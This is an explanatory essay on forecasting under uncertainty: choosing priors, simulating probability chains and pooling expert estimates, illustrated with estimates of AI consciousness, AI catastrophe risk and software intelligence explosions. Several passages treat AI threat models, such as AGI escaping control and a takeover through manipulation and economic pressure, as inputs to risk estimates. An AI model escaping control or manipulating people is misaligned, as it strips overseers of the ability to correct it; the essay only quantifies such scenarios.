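Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, faced the problem of a weakly held prior when it tried to estimate whether AI systems are conscious, meaning that they have subjective experiences. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes a calculation that starts with experts' estimates of how likely each system was to have each of 206 indicators, such as being made of carbon or solving visual puzzles. The indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, such as intelligence and biological similarity to conscious creatures, which are in turn evidence for or against consciousness.

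How much a feature counts depends on what consciousness is, which is disputed. The researchers therefore ran the model separately for 13 "stances". Some are scientific theories, and others are rules of thumb, such as the idea that a system is more likely to be conscious if interacting with it feels like interacting with a person. They averaged the 13 results, giving more weight to the stances that a small group of consciousness experts found more plausible.

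The model also needs a prior, the probability that a system is conscious before anyone looks at its indicators. The researchers used one in six for every system, including humans. With that prior, the model gave a median probability of 85% for humans, 49% for chickens, 8% for the leading language models of 2024 and 0.6% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

They also ran the model with priors of 10%, 50% and 90%, and found the results highly sensitive to the prior. In the table, only the one-in-six column shows the model's own results. The other columns are approximations, calculated by applying Bayes' rule to the published likelihood ratios.

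| System | Likelihood ratio | Prior of 10% | Prior of one in six | Prior of 50% | Prior of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 28 | 76% | 85% | 97% | 99.6% |
| Chickens | 4.6 | 34% | 49% | 82% | 98% |
| 2024 language models | 0.43 | 5% | 8% | 30% | 79% |

The evidence about humans is strong enough to make their consciousness probable under any of these priors. The evidence about language models only roughly halves the odds that they are conscious, so a reader who starts at 90% will still think they probably are.

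The organisation's summary, *Introduction to the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM)*, by Shiller, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2026), states that "we do not endorse these probabilities". The researchers don't claim that the prior of one in six is correct. They chose it partly because it makes the differences between systems easy to see, whereas a very high or very low prior would bunch the results together. They are more confident in the comparisons, in which the evidence counts for consciousness in chickens, against it in the language models, and much more heavily against it in ELIZA. These directions and rankings generally held under every prior they tried.

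In the discussion under the summary, Derek Shiller said the team settled on the prior of one in six early on. He added that one can also work backwards to a prior from the strength of the evidence and an opinion about what the answer should be for a familiar system. The team didn't set the prior this way but would probably have reconsidered it if the results for humans, chickens and ELIZA had all looked implausible.

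If a system with all the indicators humans have should come out 99% likely to be conscious, a likelihood ratio of 28 requires a prior of 78%, and the same prior would put the 2024 language models at about 60%. Shiller and colleagues avoid this conclusion by pointing out that the model omits some of our evidence about humans, above all each person's first-hand knowledge of being conscious. This seems a good reason not to set the prior so that humans reach 99%, but it also removes the most natural way to check the prior.

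The prior has to be the probability that an arbitrary candidate for consciousness is conscious, not the probability that a reader gives today to chickens being conscious. As *Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness* explains, today's opinion already takes into account facts about chickens, such as their being animals, so using it as the prior would count those facts twice. Defining the prior this way again raises the problem of choosing a reference class. For an AI system, Shiller and colleagues ask whether the class should be all complex machines, all computers or all chatbots developed after 2022.

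The choice of stance matters almost as much as the prior. With a prior of one in six, the medians for 2024 language models range from 2% under the stances that emphasise biology or electromagnetic fields to 57% under the one that emphasises complex thinking. That is about a 65-fold difference in odds, compared with an 81-fold difference between priors of 10% and 90%.

### Starting high and starting low

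*Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness* reports an impression that people who think either chickens or language models are conscious usually find consciousness in the other more plausible too, even though the stances that favour it in language models tend to give chickens low scores. The paper suggests that these people start with a higher prior for everything. The impression is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the arithmetic, since moving the prior from 10% to 50% greatly raises the final probability for both.

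Ben Garfinkel, who put the risk at 0.4% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, has observed something similar in debates about AI risk. Some people seem to start near 50% and ask what we would expect to see if AI were not going to kill everyone, as though they needed evidence to lower their estimate. Others, including Garfinkel, start low and feel that somebody has to argue them up. He finds it unsurprising that their estimates differ so much, because arguments and evidence about hard-to-analyse risks can move people only so far.

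Suppose one person starts at 50% and another at 1%, and both hear an argument for danger that they agree has a likelihood ratio of 5. The first goes to 83% and the second to 5%. An equally strong argument for safety would have moved them to 17% and 0.2% instead. The first person is therefore more worried after a good argument for safety than the second is after a good argument for danger. Each may conclude that the other isn't listening, although both changed their odds by the same factor.

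Garfinkel adds that it is unclear how to choose a prior for AI risk, and even a little unclear what "prior" means here. Someone's prior depends on what they count as evidence. One person may start at 50% because they have already taken into account what humans, as the more intelligent species, have done to other animals. Another may start at 1%, treat the same history as an argument with a likelihood ratio of 99, and also arrive at 50%. These two people don't disagree, but it would be a mistake to start at 50% because of the comparison with animals and then raise the estimate for the same reason.

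He also suspects that AI stays near the top of lists of existential risks partly because it is hard to analyse. Someone who first hears of a possible danger might reasonably give it a credence of about 10%. If research could then settle the matter, there would be a 90% chance of the worry fading. Climate scientists have records of past temperature changes and models that have been tested, so people can become fairly confident about that risk. For AI, he saw mainly loose analogies, abstract arguments and observations of systems that played video games. Researchers now have far more capable systems to study.

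Garfinkel doesn't think this makes the worry irrational. A person can believe that clearer knowledge would probably reassure them and still be right to worry until they have it. But if an estimate has stayed at 10% for years, that may be because nobody has found evidence strong enough to change it.

### What to report besides one number

The simplest remedy is to report the result under several priors, as Davidson did with low, central and high inputs that gave probabilities of AGI by 2036 from 1% to 18%. Readers can then find the result for the prior closest to their own and check whether a conclusion holds under every prior shown. This takes the forecaster little extra work, but someone still has to choose which priors to include, and readers may treat the middle result as the answer.

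A forecaster can also report the strength of the evidence separately and let readers supply the prior. Shiller and colleagues recommend roughly this for their own results. A reader can multiply their own prior odds by the likelihood ratio of 0.43 for language models without accepting the prior of one in six. Separate reporting also shows whether two people disagree about the evidence or only about the prior. The organisers of the collaboration between concerned and sceptical forecasters could ask both groups for likelihood ratios on the same list of facts. If the ratios matched, the whole 208-fold difference in the groups' odds would come from their priors.

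But likelihood ratios are judgements too. In the consciousness model, the researchers chose a nine-point scale on which "strong" support starts as a ratio of 8 and "overwhelming" support as 50. When they merged the nine categories into five, the results mostly moved in the same directions but by less. Under global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to a central store that broadcasts information to the rest of the mind, the figure for humans fell from about 80% to about 40%. With a prior of one in six, this means the likelihood ratio fell from 20 to 3.3.

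Averaging over theories also makes the apparent strength of the evidence depend on the prior. Suppose two theories are equally plausible, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 under one and 0.1 under the other. From a prior of one in six, the posteriors are 44% and 2%, which average to 23%, so the evidence seems to support the claim. From a prior of 50%, they are 80% and 9%, which average to 45%, so the same evidence seems to count against it. This may be why the model's figure for humans was 95% from a prior of 50%, when the ratio calculated from the one-in-six results implies 97%. Reporting a separate ratio for each theory avoids the problem but makes the report longer.

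*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which builds on the consciousness model, points out that a ratio estimated for humans may not hold for a very different kind of system. If a test can't be carried out on an AI, its ratio should be 1, and the missing result shouldn't be counted as a sign of absence. If the AI learned to imitate people, human-like behaviour is weaker evidence than it would be in an animal. People who estimate the risk of an AI takeover from the history of human conquest or of earlier technologies also face the question of whether their evidence applies to AI.

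Robust Bayesian analysis replaces the single prior with a set of priors. The forecaster updates each one by Bayes' rule and reports the lowest and highest results. If the set runs from 0.1% to 10%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 gives a range from 2% to 69%. Every prior in the set then gives a probability above 1%, but the range is too wide to show whether the outcome is likely. With a ratio of 1/20, the range is 0.005% to 0.55%, so every prior in the set gives a probability below 1%. The set can also include priors of different firmness. A set containing only Beta(1, 9) and Beta(10, 90) gives exactly 10% at first but 5% to 9% after ten failures, because the firmer prior moves less.

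This method suits people who can't choose between 0.1% and 10%. But they must still choose the ends of the set, and those may be as arbitrary as a single prior. Evidence about the case at hand multiplies the odds at both ends by the same number, so the ratio between them never changes. A set that contains every prior from 0% to 100% will still run from 0% to 100% after any amount of such evidence. If the forecaster instead takes a weighted average of the priors, as Davidson did with his versions, the result is a single prior that depends on the weights.

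Lewis proposes keeping the precise figure and stating how firm it is. A forecaster might put the chance of a famine in South Sudan this year at 12%, and add that another five hours of work would probably move the estimate by six percentage points. Many people would round to 10% or say "fairly unlikely" to avoid sounding surer than they are. Lewis objects that this throws away information and doesn't tell readers how unsure the forecaster is. If the estimate is then multiplied with other probabilities, rounding 12% to 10% also lowers the result by a sixth.

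Lewis cites research in which rounding forecasts into seven bins made every group of forecasters less accurate, while rounding to the nearest ten percentage points measurably reduced accuracy only for superforecasters. He thinks the other groups probably lost accuracy too, but too little for the tests to detect. A stranger who hears an unrounded figure such as "12.4%" may assume an expert is speaking. Stating how firmly the figure is held is meant to prevent that, but it helps only if people repeat the statement along with the number, and headlines usually have room for only one figure.

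Forecasters who predict how far their estimates will move can later compare that prediction with what happened. Carlsmith in effect made such a prediction when he gave a range of 1% to 10%. He later revised his estimate to above 10%, which suggests that even this wide range may have been too narrow.

How firm an AI forecast looks depends on what the forecaster imagines learning. Five more hours of reading might hardly change someone's 10%, because there is little decisive evidence to read. By that measure the estimate is as firm as the 50% for a coin toss, though it may rest on almost nothing. Lewis also suggests giving a range for what a better forecaster would say, such as "12%, but a panel of superforecasters might say anything from 0% to 45%". This is more informative when research has stalled, because it allows that the forecaster's starting point may have been badly wrong.

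## What changes when each input is a range instead of a single number?

A forecaster who is unsure of one input can report the result for a low, a middle and a high value. With six uncertain inputs, three values each make 729 combinations. Monte Carlo simulation samples combinations instead of calculating the result for every one. The forecaster gives each input a distribution, which sets how probable each of its values is. A computer then draws one value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show the average and how widely the answer could vary.

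### Inputs that move together

Suppose a chain has two steps, and the forecaster thinks the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The product is 1% if both are low, 9% if one is low and the other is high, and 81% if both are high. How likely each product is depends on whether the two inputs are correlated.

| The two inputs | Product of 1% | Product of 9% | Product of 81% | Average product |
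|---|---|---|---|---|
| are independent | 25% of runs | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| always move together | 50% | never | 50% | 41% |
| always move oppositely | never | 100% | never | 9% |

Each step averages 50% in every row. The differences come from the covariance, which measures how far two quantities tend to be above or below their averages at the same time:

average of (x × y) = average of x × average of y + covariance of x and y

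Here each input is always 40 percentage points from its average, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, when the inputs move together and −0.16 when they move in opposite directions. If the inputs are independent, the covariance is zero and the average of the product is the product of the averages. A simulation then shows the spread of the results but can't change their average.

Conditional probabilities don't remove this problem. In Carlsmith's chain they account for one event making another more likely, but the errors in his estimates can still be correlated. If his 40% for the third premise is too low, his 40% for the fifth may be too, perhaps because he underestimated how capable the systems would be. The effect grows with the number of steps. For four steps like those in the table, the combined probability averages 6% if they are independent and 33% if they all move together.

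When inputs share a cause, a forecaster can draw a value for that cause first, then draw the other inputs given that value. One entry to a 2022 essay contest on AI risk did so with a network of 11 linked claims. For example, whether anyone has a workable design for AGI affected the probabilities that AGI gets built, has the wrong goals, escapes control and has enough power to cause a catastrophe. The network gave a 1.7% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AGI by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100. But a claim with four causes needs 16 conditional probabilities, one for each combination of true and false causes, and many of the numbers in this network were placeholders.

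### "Dissolving" AI risk

Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), another entry to the contest, became a standard example of applying simulation to a chain of probabilities. Bates surveyed 42 readers of three online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. They estimated the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's. The survey assumed that someone invents AGI, set no deadline, and added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately use AGI to cause a catastrophe.

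Bates simulated 5,000 chains, each made by picking a random respondent's answer to each of the six questions and multiplying the answers. Just over half of the chains gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, and put the best single estimate at 1.6%.

Many of the results are low because a low draw reduces the product by more than a high draw can make up for. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth draw of 100%, the highest possible, leaves the product at 1.3%.

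The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by multiplying the odds from all 5,000 chains and taking the 5,000th root. It tends to be closer to a typical chain than the plain average is. Other methods give very different figures from the same survey.

| Method | Risk |
|---|---|
| Ask respondents for the overall risk, then take the geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |
| Take the geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
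| Multiply each respondent's own six answers, then take the plain average | 17.3% |
| Take the plain average of the simulated chains | 9.7% |
| Multiply each respondent's own six answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Take the geometric mean of odds of the simulated chains | 1.6% |

Multiplying the plain averages for the six steps also gives 9.7%, without any simulation, so replacing single numbers with ranges did not change the average. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% depends on how Bates summarised the results.

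### The typical world and the average one

Readers objected that a decision should depend on the average risk. If each simulated chain represents a world we might be in, the probability of catastrophe is the average of the chains' risks, weighted by how likely each world is. In Bates's results, 7.6% of the chains had a risk above 35%. Those chains alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points (7.6% × 35%), so the overall probability can't be 1.6%.

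One reader illustrated the point with a bet on two coins, which you win only if both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. If you gain $80 for a win and lose $20 otherwise, the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a 9% chance of winning, so anyone who relied on it would turn the bet down.

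The typical result also depends on whether the chain leads to catastrophe or to survival. With the two independent steps that are each 10% or 90% likely, the median risk is 9% if catastrophe requires both steps and 91% if survival requires both. The average risks are 25% and 75%, the same as if each step had a single estimate of 50%. Uncertainty about the steps therefore makes the typical world look safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second.

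Bates, who only weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds, replied that the choice of average was a side issue and that any single figure hides what matters. Suppose you buy a house with a 10% annual risk of an electrical fire, then learn that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if somebody else did. The average may still be 10%, but you would now want to find out who did the wiring so that you could either replace it or stop worrying. Bates similarly wants funders to find out whether the risk from AI is high or low, because the two cases call for different policies.

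Studying the spread is useful because it shows how much an investigation could be worth. But an owner who can't yet identify the electrician should still buy insurance as if the risk were 10%, not 1.6%.

### Is disagreement a range of possible worlds?

Bates took the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had applied it to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when so many places seem habitable. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the galaxy has ten billion other civilisations or none. The average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance that we are alone. The average is misleading here because we want to know how likely it is that there are no others.

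With AI, the quantity that varies is itself the probability of catastrophe, so its average is the overall probability we want to know. Bates's distribution also describes differences between people's opinions, whereas the number of civilisations is a fact about the galaxy.

A simulation built from single-number survey answers can miss uncertainty that every respondent has. One respondent might say 50% because they think our survival depends on something like a coin toss. Another might say 50% because they think making AI safe is equally likely to be easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or nearly hopeless, with a 1% chance. If everyone reasoned like the second respondent, every answer would be 50% and the simulation would show no spread, even though they all believed that we live in either a very safe world or a very dangerous one.

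Mixing answers from different people can also produce combinations that nobody gave. Suppose one person gives each of six steps a 10% probability and another gives each step 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average to 47%. If the computer picks between them separately at each step, the average falls to 2.6%, because only one in 64 chains takes all six answers from the more worried person. In Bates's survey, mixing lowered the average from 17.3% to 9.7%, which suggests that people worried about one step tended to worry about others.

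Bates acknowledged this dependence as the essay's biggest limitation but thought it too weak to overturn the conclusion. The correlations were mostly with one question, about the difficulty of making AI safe, and an error of about half seemed tolerable when opinions differed by factors of ten or more. Bates conceded that a survey of interested people may not give a reliable distribution of the risk, but expected any group that disagreed so widely to produce the same skew.

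When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the most extreme answers. Low-risk worlds were still common, but very low risks became much rarer. The essay won a third prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, although the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

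### An interactive version of Carlsmith's chain

In 2023, researchers turned Carlsmith's chain into an interactive web model to show what they called a "model-based approach" to AI risk. Users move a slider for each premise, choose which reviewers' estimates to include, and see how the result changes. The model turns the reviewers' disagreement into ranges by fitting a bell curve to the logarithms of their odds.

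The researchers then started from Carlsmith's own estimates and gradually widened all six ranges. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the average barely changed. They concluded that the fall in risk was an illusion.

The model also lets users combine the chain with broader arguments, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom or humans' displacement of other species, and choose how much weight to give each. This makes it easier to see whether two people disagree about a premise or about how far to trust the whole chain. The researchers hoped for a result like that of an earlier model of what to do with old oil platforms off California. After that model was used, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. People who argue about AI have far less data to put into a shared model, and they still have to guess the weights.

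Using ranges also doesn't fix a badly chosen step. At a workshop on the model, participants found that Carlsmith's fourth premise, a trillion dollars of damage, didn't fit well with a takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. A wider range for the probability of that damage wouldn't fix this if the takeover could happen without it.

### How fast could AI improve its own software?

Simulation is more useful for questions about speed, where many inputs are quantities and the spread of outcomes is part of the answer. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models an AI company that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It holds the company's computing power fixed and simulates how quickly the AI systems improve their own software.

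| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r): doublings of software for each doubling of total research effort | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of adding researchers in parallel (p): doublings of pace for each doubling of researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

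For the distance to the limits, every value in the range is equally likely. For the other inputs, two intervals are equally likely if their endpoints have the same ratio, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 8 is as probable as one between 8 and 32.

Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled in usefulness every three months. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days. The time for each later doubling is

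next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. For example, with an r of 2.5 and a p of 0.3, it takes 12% less. The simulation lowers r a little after each doubling, until r reaches zero at the limits of software and progress stops.

The middle value for r began as an estimate of 1.4 from Epoch AI's data on image recognition. Forethought doubled it to 2.8 because better training also makes AI more capable, and raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main training. It then lowered r to 3 because computing power would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit ever larger amounts of hardware, and to 1.2 because improvements should get harder to find. The final adjustment alone lowers the chance that r starts above 1 from 74% to 58%, if the range is equally wide in both cases.

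The other inputs also rest on judgement. Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model suggested initial speed-ups of 10 to 28, but Forethought chose a middle value of 8 to be cautious. For the limits, it guessed that the AI would learn 100 to a million times less efficiently than a person, and that the best possible software could learn 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficiently than a person. Recent AI progress has been about a factor of ten a year, so the two gaps together equal 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

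| Amount of AI progress | Chance that it happens within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Forethought advises readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. The simulation draws r and p independently, although both depend on how much additional thinking speeds up research. Forethought defends this by saying that its best evidence concerns r directly, so learning more about p shouldn't change r. In another version, AI speeds up research gradually before it can replace every researcher, and the simulation starts further from the limits and uses a higher r. The chance of three years' progress in one year is almost the same in that version, at 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%.

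*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves that when the range for r includes values just above 1, the average wait for an explosion can be infinite even if an explosion is certain to happen. Suppose, as an invented example, that the wait is 1/x years and x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The median wait is two years, but there is a 10% chance of waiting more than 10 years, a 1% chance of more than 100 and a 0.1% chance of more than 1,000. These rare, enormous waits make the average infinite. A simulation would still produce a finite average, but that average would tend to keep growing as the number of runs increased. The median wait, or the probability of an explosion by a given date, is more useful here. Averages of probabilities don't have this problem because a probability can't go above 100%.

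### Finding the input that matters most

The simplest test is to change one input at a time. A reader did this with Forethought's simulation, and one of its authors agreed with the analysis. Whether the simulation produces three years of progress in one year depends most on r, and almost as much on the initial speed-up. The limits of software hardly matter, because they are usually much more than three years of progress away.

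Removing the limits raises the probability of ten years of progress in one year from 18% to about 60%, and so does setting r to its highest value. Changing the initial speed-up moves the probability by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Forethought considers the distance to the limits its most uncertain input, so the three-year result is more reliable than the ten-year one.

Changing one input at a time can mislead when the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose an explosion happens only if two independent conditions both hold, and each has a 50% chance of holding. Changing either condition alone prevents the explosion if both held at the start, but has no effect if neither did.

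Variance-based sensitivity analysis avoids this by averaging over all the starting points. Variance measures how widely a set of results is spread around its average. The forecaster fixes one input at each of its possible values in turn, averages the result over all the others, and calculates how much those averages vary:

share due to input x = variance of (average result given x) / total variance of the result

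In the example, an explosion has a 25% chance, so the variance is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Learning whether one condition holds changes the chance to either 50% or 0%, which have a variance of 0.0625. Each condition therefore accounts for a third of the total variance, and the remaining third comes from the way they combine.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this method to a simulation with six uncertain inputs, to identify which ones researchers and policymakers should focus on. In this simulation, an explosion also requires two conditions to hold at once. Identifying the most important inputs is even more useful in larger models. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* includes an analysis of parameter importance and a simulation with 10,000 samples, which it repeats with a more aggressive range for the computation needed to automate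 all work. The model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) has so many inputs that one user found them overwhelming, though its website puts the five most influential on the main sliders.

These rankings depend on the ranges the forecaster chose. If the forecaster in the two-condition example becomes 99% sure that one condition holds, its share of the variance drops from 33% to 1%, and the other's rises to 98%. If that confidence is misplaced, researchers who follow the analysis will neglect the condition they most need to study.

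## How should the estimates of many people be combined?

Bates's survey of 42 people gave risk estimates from 1.6% to 23.2%, depending partly on how Bates averaged the answers. The choice of average matters even when people estimate a single probability directly, without a chain of steps. Suppose four people put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, and someone has to report one figure for the group.

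The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number, which is 15.3%. The median is the middle estimate or, for an even number of people, the point halfway between the two middle ones, which is 5.5%. Bates preferred the geometric mean of odds, which for n people is

pooled odds = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ)^(1/n)

The four people's odds are 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Their product is 1 to 890,109, and its fourth root is about 1 to 30.7, a probability of 3.2%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, so forecasters also call this method averaging log odds.

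| The four estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| 0%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 99% | 27.5% | 5.5% | 9.3% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimate. The 50% alone contributes 12.5 of the 15.3 percentage points, and it makes almost no difference whether the most sceptical person says one in a thousand or one in a million. With the geometric mean of odds, changing that answer from one in a thousand to one in a million divides the result by more than five. One very low answer matters less in a larger group. Among 88 people, lowering one person's odds by a factor of 1,000 lowers the pooled odds by only 8%. But a single answer of exactly zero makes the pooled figure zero in a group of any size.

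### What each rule assumes about why people differ

Averaging probabilities is exactly right if one of the four people has the correct model of the situation, the others' estimates add no information, and we can't tell which person it is. Each estimate then has a one-in-four chance of being the right one, so the combined probability is their average, 15.3%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean for this reason and because it keeps the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes consistent.

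Suppose exactly one of three futures will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different future and 25% to each of the other two. The arithmetic mean gives every future one third. The geometric mean of odds gives every future 32.5%, so the total is 97.4%. A forecaster can rescale the figures to add up to 100%, but then the pooled probability of one future depends on whether the experts were also asked about the others.

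The geometric mean of odds suits a group in which everyone has weighed all the arguments but made a random error that is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds by a given factor. It can also work well when some people know more than others. In the discussion under *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a reader simulated experts who follow the same stream of evidence for different lengths of time. Those who had followed it for longer tended to give more extreme probabilities, so the geometric mean of odds, which responds strongly to extreme answers, was more accurate than the arithmetic mean.

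The median is useful when a few answers may be careless or dishonest, because one absurd number can't move it far. But it doesn't reflect how far the other estimates lie from the middle.

You can't tell from the numbers alone which of these situations applies. Another reader imagined ten people estimating the chance that a lottery ticket wins. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would wrongly make the ticket look like a good investment. Someone replied with an example in which the estimates are the same but the tenth person is right. The ten people are asked for the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine see that the sequence is long and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that every variant of the COVID-19 virus contains it, and says one in ten.

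### Pooling before and after new evidence

If everyone agrees on the likelihood ratio of a new piece of evidence, it seems natural that a group should reach the same figure whether it pools first and then updates, or updates first and then pools. The geometric mean of odds has this property. If each person's odds are multiplied by L, the pooled odds are multiplied by L as well:

(O₁L × O₂L)^(1/2) = L × (O₁ × O₂)^(1/2)

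The median also has this property for a single yes-or-no claim if the number of people is odd, because the same person's estimate stays in the middle.

With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on whether estimates are averaged before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose one person starts at 1% and another at 50%, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10. If each person updates separately, they reach 9% and 91%, which average to 50%. Averaging first gives 25.5%, and updating that gives 77%.

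Defenders of the arithmetic mean reply that the two people should no longer count equally. Suppose the evidence had a 50% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The person at 50% then gave the evidence a 27.5% chance of appearing, and the person at 1% gave it about 5.5%. If each person's weight rises in proportion to the chance they gave the evidence, the weights become 83% and 17%, and the weighted average of the updated estimates is also 77%. So the arithmetic mean is consistent with Bayes' rule if the weights are revised after every piece of evidence, which surveys that report a plain average don't do.

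### Extremizing

All three rules give a figure between the lowest and highest estimates, but when people hold different evidence, the right answer can lie outside that range. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives the example of a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it and gets heads. Anyone who sees this should put the chance that the coin has two heads at 2/3. If two people both report 2/3 after seeing the same flip, the pooled figure should also be 2/3. If they both report 2/3 after seeing separate flips of the coin, it has landed heads twice, and the pooled figure should be 4/5.

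Extremizing is the usual correction for evidence that people don't share. The simplest version raises the pooled odds to a power above 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. With a power of 2, a pooled 10% (odds of 1 to 9) becomes 1.2% (1 to 81).

This version assumes that everyone started from a prior of 50%. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, the push should be away from the prior, since each person's private evidence is what moved them from it. Written with odds, and with d for the strength of the push, the general rule is

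new odds = prior odds × (pooled odds / prior odds)^d

For rare outcomes, the prior can reverse the direction of the correction. Suppose the pooled probability of catastrophe is 5% and d is 1.73. If the forecasters started from 50%, their evidence pointed towards safety, and the correction lowers the estimate to 0.6%. If they started from 1%, their evidence pointed towards danger, and it raises the estimate to 15%. Nobody knows what prior the members of an AI panel started from, or whether they shared one, so it isn't clear that extremizing should lower their estimates of catastrophe.

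The factor 1.73, the square root of 3, comes from Neyman and Roughgarden's *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021). They looked for a rule that does well even in the worst case for someone who knows the prior but not how the forecasters' evidence overlaps. They assumed that each extra person's evidence adds less than the last, and found that the best factor approaches 1.73 as the group grows. With seven forecasters, extremizing guarantees at least 31% of the improvement on the prior that someone with all their evidence could make. The plain average guarantees 25%, and picking one forecaster at random guarantees 14%. Their proof covers averages of numerical forecasts, such as forecasts of economic growth, and others have proposed extending the factor to odds.

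No rule for combining estimates can guarantee anything about the accuracy of the result without some assumption about the evidence. In one of Neyman and Roughgarden's examples, two experts each see one of two independent random bits (0 or 1) and estimate the probability that the bits differ. Each expert says 50% whatever they see, so no rule can recover the answer from their estimates, even though the two bits together determine it.

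Extremizing is a mistake when forecasters mostly share their evidence. Many people who estimate AI risk have read the same few reports and know one another's figures. The problem is worse for the 241 language models in Kauk's study.

### Tests on questions with known answers

Satopää and colleagues had earlier compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. Raising the pooled odds to a power above 1 (extremizing) improved accuracy further, and the best power was somewhere between about 1.2 and 3.9.

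A later comparison used 899 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Pooling rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
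|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| The same, extremized away from 50% | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| The same, extremized away from 36% | 0.120 | 0.106 |

Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean of odds. Extremizing also helped, especially when it pushed forecasts away from 36%, the share of these questions that turned out "yes". Forecasters would not have known that share in advance, though it was fairly stable over time. Part of the gain may have arisen simply because Metaculus's pooled forecasts were too close to 50% before 2020, and much less so afterwards. An earlier test of extremizing with a power of 2.5, on mostly the same questions, found almost no gain in the Brier score and a loss on a measure that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

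Metaculus also published its own pooled forecast, which weighted people by their track records. On the 774 questions where this forecast was available, it scored 0.111, about as well as the best simple rules that didn't use hindsight. It did less well on the more recent questions, so weighting by track record doesn't reliably beat simple rules, even on a site with hundreds of resolved questions.

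These results favour the geometric mean of odds for ordinary forecasting, but they are much weaker evidence for how to combine estimates of extinction risk. When everyone's estimate lies between 10% and 90%, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by less than three percentage points. In a 1978 experiment with 11 groups of four people and 100 trivia questions, the two rules performed about equally well, but the individual estimates ranged only from 5% to 95%. Estimates of AI risk lie largely outside that range, where the choice of rule can change the answer tenfold.

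The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 cases. A forecaster who always says 1% scores only 0.00008 worse than one who always says 0.1%. That is about a hundredth of the gap between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds in the equal-weights column. Detecting this difference would take a huge number of resolved questions, even though the first forecaster overstates the risk tenfold.

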